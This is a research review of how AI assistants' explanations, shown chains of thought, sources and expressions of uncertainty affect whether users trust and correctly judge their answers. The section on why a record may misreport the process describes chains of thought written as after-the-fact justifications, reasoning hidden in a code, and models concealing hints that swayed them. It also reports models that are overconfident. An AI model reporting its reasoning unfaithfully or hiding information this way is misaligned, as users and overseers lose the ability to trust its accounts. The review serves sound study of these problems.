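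The second experiment varied length and stated confidence separately for the other 179 participants. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long explanations. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference versus no difference, was 25 for long explanations over short ones and above 100 for short ones over none.

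The longer explanations did not improve discrimination, which averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The data fit the hypothesis of no difference about four times as well as the hypothesis of a difference. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

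Steyvers and colleagues also examined what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the judgements where the stated confidence and the internal probability were both low, both medium or both high. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling the models' correct answers from incorrect ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they knew too little to replace an answer they now doubted.

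The study measured trust and did not test whether participants had learned enough to explain the subject afterwards or solve a new problem. A novice could learn from the table how a bond's price follows from the interest rate and still be unable to judge whether an explanation of an unfamiliar law is sound. The long explanations also weren't designed for teaching, since the researchers obtained them by leaving out the instruction to be brief. So the finding is compatible with definitions and worked examples helping novices learn.

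However, the finding does mean that when novices find a longer answer more convincing, this is little evidence that they have learned more from it. It also means that when an answer is wrong, a fuller explanation gives novices more reason to believe it, unless the explanation contains something they can check.

### When the assistant doesn't know the reader's level

An assistant often has to judge what a user knows from only a typed question. Cao and Huang had GPT-4o judge the user's level from the same questions five times. It answered "unknown" in 28% of cases on one set of questions and 83% on another. Its judgements also changed between runs, with agreement of 0.41 and 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Technical wording can also mislead, since a novice can paste in a question from a website.

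An assistant can infer a person's expertise more accurately when it knows something about them. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ten of a student's earlier questions, with the level the student had reported for each. The model's estimates from the wording of a new question differed from the reported level by an average of 0.49 on a five-point scale. Adding data on typing speed, pauses and corrections reduced the error to 0.40. In one case, a self-described expert asked for everything the model knew about two methods of scheduling computer processes. The wording alone suggested a novice, but the model corrected its estimate when it also had data on the student's fluent typing.

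Just over half of the questions came from students who called themselves novices, so answering "novice" every time would have given an error of about 0.95, by the study's own counts. The strongest competing method did worse, with an error of 1.16, so comparing against it makes the improvement look larger than it is. Most of the real improvement came from the earlier questions and the wording, and the typing data added a little more. Park and colleagues warn that such data raise privacy concerns and could be unfair to people with motor impairments.

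The assistant can also ask users what they know before answering. Cao and Huang's method, PASSING, asks about the ideas behind the user's question. With GPT-4o and simulated users, it needed about 1.2 questions on average and identified the user's level correctly in 77% of conversations on one set of questions and 87% on the other. Methods that did not ask were right 16% to 20% of the time, no better than guessing among the five levels. In a test with people, PASSING was right in 56% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. The participants were ten graduate students in computer science and AI who played every level from novice to expert. They rated the resulting answers as easier to understand, but because they were only pretending not to know the terms, the test can't show whether the explanations would teach a real novice.

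Asking users questions can also make them less careful with the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before recommending anything. Each participant received one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling delivery in two weeks when the lock had to be installed within one.

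Participants who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They also spent less time reviewing its recommendations, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 76% of the sound recommendations unchanged, compared with 61%, which may be reasonable because the recommendations now reflected their preferences. But they also accepted 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%. They were more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it concerned another part (43%). The recommendation matched the preference they had just stated, which may have made it harder to notice that it failed to meet a related requirement.

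Zheng and colleagues did not have the assistant ask about expertise, and their participants were making choices rather than studying a subject. A similar effect is still plausible. Novices who have just told an assistant what they don't know may assume that its answer covers those gaps, and they would have trouble noticing if it didn't.

For many questions, it may be simpler to answer first and then offer more. The assistant could say that a bond's price falls because newer bonds pay more, and that an owner who keeps the bond until the end still gets the promised payments if the borrower can pay. It could then offer to show how far the price would fall. Novices can see from this offer what they might be missing, whereas after "Let me know if you'd like more detail" they would have to work out what to ask. Any warning that could prevent a serious loss belongs in the first answer, because some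 users won't take up the offer.

When an assistant is unsure of the user's level, it can usually include a brief definition in a short answer. Ten extra words take an expert about three seconds to read, but a missing definition can make the whole answer useless to a novice. Asking about the user's level first makes more sense when the answer will be long and depends heavily on it, as with a three-month study plan.

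## When showing the reasoning helps a user check the answer

A novice may read an explanation to learn. Other users read one to decide whether to believe the answer, and an explanation helps them if it exposes mistakes. Assistants now have a lot of reasoning to show because many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some products show all of this text and others show a summary. But people use the word "reasoning" for three things: an argument for the answer, a record of how the model reached it, and sources the user can inspect.

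### Argument, record and sources

Suppose a user asks whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, and the model says no. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used this question in an experiment. An argument gives reasons for the answer, in this case that Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's roughly 440 million people, or about 48%. A record describes what led the model to its answer. It may have compared the two populations, repeated a sentence from its training data or followed a hint in the question. Sources are documents outside the model, such as a table of national populations, that the user can open and compare with the answer.

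The user can check the argument by doing one division and check the two figures against a source. A record instead shows whether the model used a method that will also work next time.

When an AI gives reasons for an answer, people easily mistake them for a record of its actual reasoning. Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT's help. Nine took its explanations as a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answers, in some cases because the explanation proceeded step by step or cited sources. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this.

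### Why a record may misreport the process

A record is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three reasons why a chain of thought may be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. The text may help the model compute the answer without describing the computation. The text may also carry information in a hidden code.

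One way to test faithfulness is to put a misleading hint in a question and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports such a test on models that anyone can download. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint influenced the model, neither the chain of thought nor the visible answer acknowledged it. When the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, the visible answer left this out 55.4% of the time. A user who reads only the visible answer would therefore often miss an influence mentioned in the chain of thought.

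Users can't easily look up how faithful a particular model's stated reasoning is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Anthropic and OpenAI both publish faithfulness evaluations but conduct and report them differently, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

Written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it misreports how the model reached its answer, and still contain a sound argument. Suppose a man tells an assistant that he thinks his hotel bill should come to $492, and the assistant adopts his figure and then writes a calculation that arrives at it. The calculation doesn't show that the figure came from him, but he can still check every line, and if the lines are right, so is the total. If the model instead multiplied wrongly and recorded its steps faithfully, the total would still be wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of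 Verifiability*, therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to whether an explanation helps someone decide. Faithfulness matters more to an auditor checking whether the model generally adopts users' figures, since the next user may supply a wrong one.

### The cost of finding an error

Showing the reasoning helps a user decide whether to accept an answer if it reduces the time, effort or new knowledge they need to find an error. In the hotel example, the assistant might write, "Three nights at $140 is $420, 10% tax on the room is $42 and two breakfasts at $15 are $30, which makes $492." The man can redo these sums in under a minute. He may also notice that he ate three breakfasts, which the assistant could not have discovered by checking its arithmetic. If he had only the total, he would have to look up the prices and build the calculation himself.

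Suppose a woman asks about a shadow on a scan of her lung, and the assistant replies that it is probably harmless because its edges are smooth and it hasn't grown in a year. She can confirm the dates of her scans, but she can't judge whether these two signs are enough or whether the assistant has overlooked a third. To find out, she would have to ask a radiologist, as she would have without the explanation, though it may help her prepare for the appointment. A radiologist might notice a gap in the same reasoning immediately, so the value of showing the reasoning depends on the reader as well as the subject.

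Fok and Weld illustrate the condition with a maze. If a program only claims that the maze has a way out, a person has to search for one to check the claim. If it also draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds. A path that runs through a wall shows that the program's evidence is bad, but doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, use the same idea to explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations, since checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They also present evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, the failure to correct an AI system's wrong answers.

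Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. It did in five, and in all five, people working with the AI system did better than either people or the system alone. In the other 24, explanations brought no clear benefit of this kind. People working with the system did outperform both in three of those, but they did equally well when given only its answers and confidence scores. The pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld classified the experiments after their results were known, so later experiments provide a fairer test.

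### Explanations compared with sources

Early evidence on chatbots came from Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge whether 20 claims each were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, aiming to make them hard to verify. Participants who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Those who also read an explanation from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, were right 74% of the time. Those who read ten Wikipedia passages instead were right 73% of the time, but took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for those who read the explanation.

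Relying on the explanations carried a serious risk that these averages don't show. Readers were right 87% of the time when the explanation reached the right verdict, but only 35% of the time when it was wrong. On the claims the explanation got wrong, people with no help were right 49% of the time and people with the passages 54%. Readers who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself.

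Two years later, Kim and colleagues separated the effects of explanations from those of sources in a study of 308 people in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the assistant.

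| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the assistant was right | Agreed when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made users more likely to agree with the assistant whether it was right or wrong, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. The assistant was right half the time, and at that rate users' overall accuracy was 52.6% with sources alone, 51.5% with both, 47.7% with an explanation alone and 44.5% with neither. If the assistant had been right far more often, including an explanation would have given the highest overall accuracy.

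Some of the wrong explanations contained errors that were easy to find, but only if the reader checked for them. One answered yes to the Brazil question, then gave populations of about 213 million and 430 million, which make Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with consistent wrong explanations 83.3% of the time, and they still agreed 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted its own answer.

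The same applies to sources, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. Some of this gap may reflect differences between people who open links and people who don't. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

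The experiment also shows why raters' approval is a poor test of whether an explanation is sound. When the assistant gave an explanation but no sources, participants rated how well it justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. When it gave neither an explanation nor sources, the ratings were below 3. A reward model trained on judgements like these could learn to favour explanations whether or not they are sound.

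### Looking for planted errors

People often find errors in reasoning when they can follow it and are looking for mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them reasoning in six formats: a direct answer, plain steps, the majority result of several attempts, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller problems and a filled-in template. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning, and the researchers planted a single error in some versions.

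With plain steps, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the sound versions. With a plan followed by its execution, they identified the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms in 19.2% of the sound versions. Yet slightly more people preferred the plan format (26% compared with 22%). Breaking the task into smaller problems helped participants spot errors (90.5%) but produced the most false alarms (20.8%).

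Lim and colleagues conclude that extra structure can look helpful without making errors easier to find. The evidence for this is limited. Each participant saw each format once in this part of the study, so false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% are about two and five mistakes in 26. The difference in preference is only two people. Participants also saw all six versions of the same problem, which may have helped them notice when one differed from the others.

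Errors are harder to find when the reader has no independent way to check the answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

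Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound cases. Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to notice a missing step they have to know what should have been there. The woman with the lung scan faces this difficulty. Detection rates may be lower in ordinary use, where nobody asks the reader to look for an error.

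The more people agreed with the verdict, the more they tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82). People who missed a planted error trusted it almost as much as people who read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale), while those who noticed an error gave it 1.99. These correlations don't show cause and effect. People who liked the verdict may have read less carefully, or people who found an error may have turned against the verdict.

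Park and colleagues also examined unaltered explanations from six models, using GPT-5.2 to label the errors. Omissions were the most common error, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of explanations, though some may be steps that the model left out because they were obvious. Asking another model to check for omissions helps only partly, because a prompt that targeted them raised the detection rate from 31% to 90% but also flagged half of the sound explanations.

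An omission can cause problems even when readers know exactly what is missing. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to predict hiring decisions from ratings of education and experience. Halfway through, the researchers added a rating of each candidate's personality and told participants that the AI system didn't have it. Participants made their own prediction before seeing each of the system's recommendations. In the second half, they agreed with the recommendation 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning.

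The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. The groups with reasoning may have improved less partly because they started with higher accuracy, since they followed the system slightly more in the first half, when that was a good policy. But the reasoning evidently did not help people judge when to give their own information more weight. The length of the reasoning also made no clear difference to agreement, whereas longer explanations increased confidence in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

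### Readers who cannot check the answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. They chose problems that the participants could follow but probably not solve. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The participants were in five groups of 25, which differed in what they saw with each answer.

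| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw the full chain of thought accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, and they accepted right answers considerably more often. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest with no explanation (47.3%), compared with 41.9% with the full chain of thought. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences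 of four or seven points could easily be due to chance, and the main text reports no significance tests. The study does show that readers who can't solve a problem still accept about half the wrong answers, whatever kind of reasoning they see.

Participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the chains of thought helped them understand how the AI system had reached its answer. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could not have recorded how DeepSeek R1 reached its answers. When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but their judgements were correct only 55.8% of the time. A user's feeling of having followed the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

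### Arguments on both sides

A one-sided explanation contains only reasons to accept the answer, so the reader has to think of the objections. An argument against the answer can show the reader which step is most likely to be wrong. Even a weak argument helps, because it suggests that the model could find few good objections.

Si and colleagues tested this by showing one of their groups GPT-3.5's best case for and against each claim. On claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, accuracy rose from 35% to 56%, but where it was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. Participants mostly compared the strength of the two arguments. In about a quarter of cases, they noticed that both supported the same verdict, which usually decided their answer. The method failed when the model invented convincing evidence. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third for career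 wins. The argument for the claim repeated that ranking, while the argument against it correctly put him fifth, and some readers believed the false ranking.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Let q be the share of its answers that are right. If people's accuracy in each case stays as Si and colleagues measured it, their overall accuracy is

- one-sided explanation: 0.87q + 0.35(1 − q)
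- arguments on both sides: 0.73q + 0.56(1 − q)

Showing arguments on both sides gives better results than the ordinary explanation when the model's accuracy, q, is below 0.6, and worse results when it is above. GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims, so showing both sides did more harm than good. Palod and colleagues set their model's accuracy at 50%, which may partly explain why showing both sides looked good in their study. For a model that is right 90% of the time, showing both sides is better only if the user's mistakes are more than six times as harmful on claims the model got wrong as on claims it got right, which could be true for a drug dose but probably isn't for a trivia question.

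Si and colleagues found that arguments on both sides had no significant advantage over the Wikipedia passages. When a reliable source exists and the user has two minutes to read it, the source is probably the better check.

### Reasoning on request

Some people would say that showing the reasoning is good in itself, whether or not it improves decisions, because anyone who receives an answer from a machine deserves to know the reasons. This argument is most convincing when the answer affects someone's loan, job or medical treatment. An applicant who can't see why a lender refused her has little chance of contesting the refusal. Nobody can hold the lender accountable for its system's decisions without being able to examine how the system reached them.

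Neither aim requires every reader to read all the reasoning. The applicant needs the reasons when she considers a challenge, and an auditor needs access to many decisions because a bias against one neighbourhood may not be visible in any single case. Fok and Weld also treat auditing and debugging as separate uses of explanations, outside the scope of their argument about decisions. An assistant can therefore give the answer with the few steps the user can check, and keep the full reasoning and sources one click away.

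For the reasoning to help someone check a decision, the system has to save it when it makes the decision. If the system writes an explanation only after the applicant complains, it may produce a new argument for the same decision. Saved reasoning may also be unfaithful, citing the applicant's income while concealing a bias based on her address. An auditor should therefore resubmit the application with a different address and see whether the decision changes.

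Access on request also fails people who never ask, and the unopened sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment suggest that many don't. Someone who doesn't know that the system has her income wrong has no reason to ask for its reasoning. The answer should therefore state any assumption she could correct, such as "This assumes you earn $2,400 a month", and tell her how to challenge the decision.

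## When a statement of uncertainty helps a user decide

Few users have time to check every answer, and some could not follow the reasoning. A statement of uncertainty can help them decide which answers to check and which to use straight away, but only if the model expresses doubt mainly about answers that are wrong. Training does not ensure this, since reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt, whether or not the answer is right.

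### What a hedge is about

Suppose a tenant has moved out of a flat and asks an assistant whether she will get her full deposit back. The assistant's answer could contain four kinds of hedge.

| What the hedge is about | Example | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| An event nobody can predict | "If this goes to a hearing, you have perhaps a 60% chance." | Decide whether the claim is worth the effort |
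| The assistant's own knowledge | "I'm not sure whether you have 14 or 30 days to claim." | Look up the deadline |
| Missing facts about the user | "It depends on whether you took photographs when you moved in." | Supply the fact |
| Protection of the provider | "This is not legal advice." | Nothing in particular |

Each of the first three rows calls for a different response. Research can't establish how the tenant's hearing will end, but a minute's search will confirm the deadline. She knows whether she took photographs, so the assistant could ask her. A phrase such as "outcomes may vary" could refer to any of these doubts, so she can't tell from it what to do next.

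A probability can also be well or poorly founded. Someone who has watched a thousand such hearings and someone who is guessing may both give her a 60% chance. A careful answer therefore separates the chance of winning from how much the assistant knows about it.

Protective wording has a legitimate purpose, since a provider may need to state that its product is not a lawyer. It can also be informative if it appears only where a mistake would be serious, as in "Have a lawyer read this before you sign". But an assistant that adds "This is not legal advice" to every legal answer gives the user no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

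### Calibration and discrimination

How much users can learn from an assistant's stated confidence depends on two properties, discrimination and calibration. Confidence discriminates well if it tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. It is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. An assistant can have either property without the other.

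If an assistant gives ten answers, two of them wrong, and adds "I'm 80% sure" to each, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which two are wrong. Suppose another assistant says it is 60% sure of each right answer and 50% sure of each wrong one. It is badly calibrated, because its confidence is much too low for the right answers and much too high for the wrong ones, but a user who noticed the pattern could pick out both errors.

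Hedges in words work the same way. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer is wrong once the user has seen a hedge:

odds after the hedge = odds before × P(hedge | wrong answer) / P(hedge | right answer)

If the assistant hedges every answer, both probabilities are 1, and the odds stay at two to eight. The hedge may teach a newcomer that the assistant makes mistakes, but a permanent on-screen notice would do that too. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that the major platforms already display such notices, and that users still often accept wrong answers uncritically.

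To measure calibration, researchers often group answers by stated confidence and average the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy. This average, the expected calibration error, is 0 for perfect calibration. They often measure discrimination with the same measure as Steyvers and colleagues, on which guessing scores 0.5.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports GPT-4.1's calibration and discrimination on a task that involved choosing puzzle pieces. The model assigned its choices an average probability of 97%, but only 53% were right, and its calibration error was 0.44. Rescaling the probabilities with a single constant reduced the error to 0.16 but hardly changed discrimination, which went from 0.64 to 0.62. Developers can therefore correct overconfidence by rescaling if they know how often a model is right, but rescaling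 adds no information about which answers are wrong.

### The cost of checking and the cost of an error

Whether a hedge is worth including depends on what users do about it. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. Checking an answer costs the user 1 minute and catches every error, and acting on a wrong answer costs c minutes. The total cost is then

- no hedges, and the user checks nothing: 20c
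- hedges on all 100 answers, and the user checks them all: 100
- hedges on 20 answers, 14 of them wrong, and the user checks those 20: 20 + 6c

Targeted hedges have a lower loss than silence when 20 + 6c is below 20c, or when c exceeds 20/14 (about 1.43). Hedging everything has a lower loss than targeted hedges when 100 is below 20 + 6c, or when c exceeds about 13.3.

| Cost of acting on an error | No hedges | Targeted hedges | Hedges on everything |
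|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 | 26 | 100 |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 20 minutes | 400 | 140 | 100 |

Considering one answer at a time gives the same thresholds. A hedged answer has a 70% chance of being wrong, so checking it saves 0.7c on average and is worth a minute when c exceeds 1.43. Six of the 80 unhedged answers are wrong, or 7.5%, so checking an unhedged answer is worth a minute only when c exceeds 13.3.

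All of the benefit of hedging comes from placing hedges on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If the assistant hedged 20 answers at random, about four of them would be wrong, and the total cost would be 20 + 16c. This is more than the cost of silence when c is below 5 and more than the cost of checking everything when c is above 5, so random hedging is never the best choice.

Hedging everything also works only if users continue to heed the hedges. If each missed error wastes 20 minutes, a user who has grown tired of hedges and checks a random half of the 100 answers loses 250 minutes in total, compared with 140 with targeted hedges. She would have to check about 87 answers for hedging everything to take less time. Even if errors wasted far more time, she would have to check more than 70, because the targeted hedges already lead her to 70% of the errors.

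In practice, a user may check an answer and still miss the error, or reject a correct answer because it was hedged, without checking it.

### Hedges in a shared puzzle

Poelitz and colleagues tested how much the placement of hedges matters when a person and a model solve a puzzle together. The person sees a pattern of four blocks and describes a piece. The model chooses one of 24 similar pieces, places it and writes a short message. The uncertainty is about which piece the person meant, so this is a case where the user hasn't given the model enough information.

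In the experiment, 210 adults in the United Kingdom read recorded exchanges and judged the model's placements as if they had given the instructions themselves. They said whether they would accept each placement, undo it, ask the model to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. About 36% of the placements were right. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
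|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges placed only on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original message, people could not tell right placements from wrong ones. Describing the piece added only about five words and made people significantly less likely to accept errors, probably because they could compare the description with the instruction. The description did not change how confident the model seemed to them.

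For the version with hedges only on errors, the researchers used the correct solution to choose which placements to hedge, and they hedged about half of the wrong ones. Acceptance of those placements fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%, a significant difference. Acceptance of correct placements fell from 79% to 74%, which was not significant.

In ordinary use, an assistant can't check its answers against a correct solution, so the researchers tested a version that hedged whenever the model's own estimate of its uncertainty passed a fixed level. It hedged 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones, so 69% of its hedges were on errors. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, which was not a statistically significant drop. Acceptance of the 13 hedged right placements fell from 87% to 49%, but the researchers did not test that difference separately. Across all right placements,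 acceptance fell by 18 percentage points, which was also not significant.

When hedges appeared only on errors, participants accepted right placements 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was significantly smaller, at 10 points, with the model's own hedges.

Hedging at random would have done nearly as well as the model's 69% precision, because about 64% of the placements were wrong. The model's uncertainty had a discrimination of 0.5 on these placements, which is no better than guessing. The experiment therefore compared perfect hedges with nearly random ones. Hedges of intermediate quality, such as those in the cost example, might well have helped.

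Participants may also have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that a statement was correct. When the model's own hedges missed an error, participants accepted it 62% of the time, compared with 56% when nothing carried a hedge. But when the hedges were perfectly placed, acceptance of the errors they didn't cover fell from 51% to 37%, perhaps because accurate hedges made people more careful in general. The researchers did not report separate tests of these changes.

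The study measured what people said they would do, and their choices had no effect on the recorded game. It also treated every response other than acceptance as the same. Asking the model to verify a correct placement takes a few seconds, while undoing the placement loses a correct move, so the harm from a misplaced hedge could be small or large.

### How people respond to different wordings

People may dislike an adviser who expresses self-doubt without disliking uncertain advice. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) distinguishes between the two in 11 studies, in which 4,806 participants received advice and then made forecasts. Many of the forecasts were about sports games, with advice based on betting markets.

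Participants rated advisers who began with "I am not sure, but I think" lower than confident advisers. Other advisers were uncertain about the game itself. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples such as a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs would win, or a predicted total of between 197 and 217 points in a basketball game. Participants rated this advice at least as highly as definite predictions, and most preferred the uncertain advice when they had to choose between two advisers. The only exception was that people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

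An assistant that knows the odds of an unpredictable event should therefore state them, because "I'm not sure" would suggest ignorance it doesn't have. But the ratings measure approval, and the advice in these studies was always good. When an assistant doesn't know a deadline, users may rate it lower for admitting this and still be better off. Sports forecasts may also be a favourable case, since everyone knows nobody can be certain of the result.

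First-person doubt strongly affects whether people use an answer. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. Still, people almost always ignored the "I'm not sure" answers, and if half of those answers are right, users lose a lot of correct information.

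Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested expressions of uncertainty with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person doubt reduced participants' confidence in the system and made them less likely to agree with it. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, the effect was weaker for impersonal wording such as "there is an uncertainty, but". A summary of the paper on Hugging Face reports more accurate answers, but Poelitz and colleagues say the study found no improvement. Less agreement is not necessarily a benefit, because people who distrusted every answer equally would also agree less. Microsoft's design guide, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends first-person doubt to reduce overreliance but warns that such measures can backfire, and advises developers to test them with their own users.

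Stating doubt as a number is more precise than using a phrase, but it can mislead if the number is wrong. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, had people answer yes-or-no reasoning questions and then revise their answers after seeing a model's. Seeing the model's answer improved accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, and also showing the model's stated confidence did not significantly increase that gain. Participants' overconfidence rose by 4.2 points when they saw the answer alone and by 7.6 when they also saw the confidence. All five models in the study, including the most accurate, OpenAI's o1, overestimated how often they were right, by 20% to 60%.

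### Doubt about a word, a step or a whole answer

A long answer can be right in most places and wrong in one, so a single statement of doubt may be too coarse. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people in the United States eight hard medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini that were wrong half the time. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. Another saw a bar giving the uncertainty of the whole answer, a third saw a diagram giving the uncertainty of each step of the argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Everyone could open the assistant's links or search the web.

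Participants who saw highlighted words agreed with the assistant 73.0% of the time, significantly more than the 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty. The other two displays did not significantly change agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw figures for each step searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2%.

That reduction may be less worrying than it looks, because people with the step-by-step figures searched more than twice as often when the assistant was wrong (33.9% of questions) as when it was right (15.7%). But this did not lead to better decisions. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups, with no significant differences.

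The quality of the uncertainty estimates may explain the lack of improvement. The researchers did not select answers with good estimates, because they wanted to reproduce what users would see in practice, and they note that models are often overconfident even when wrong. The highlighting shows how likely the model was to choose each word, which can be low simply because "large" and "big" both fit, even when the fact is not in doubt. The displays also differed in layout and in how they estimated uncertainty, as well as in how finely they divided the answer. The study therefore can't establish whether good estimates for each step would help.

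### Whether current models can supply useful hedges

A hedge is useful only if the model's uncertainty distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and the wording conveys that uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues found problems with both in GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When instructions became vaguer, the models made more errors and reported more uncertainty, as they should. But when the researchers added pieces that resembled the correct one, errors rose sharply while reported uncertainty barely changed. The models often chose a single look-alike almost as confidently as they would have chosen the correct piece. Hedging every placement with above-median uncertainty would have flagged 57% to 68% of the wrong ones, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones.

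The models rarely asked which piece the person meant, though asking would often have resolved the doubt. With images of the board, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked twice as often on turns where the model in the original recordings had chosen the wrong piece (22.3% compared with 11.1%), so its questions were at least partly well placed.

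In other tests, models used hedges accurately but too rarely. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) groups answers from two openly available models, Qwen and Llama, by the hedge each contained. Qwen was right 79.9% of the time when it expressed confidence, 41.7% when it used a phrase like "I believe" and 28.3% when it used one like "not sure". Llama's accuracy fell in the same order.

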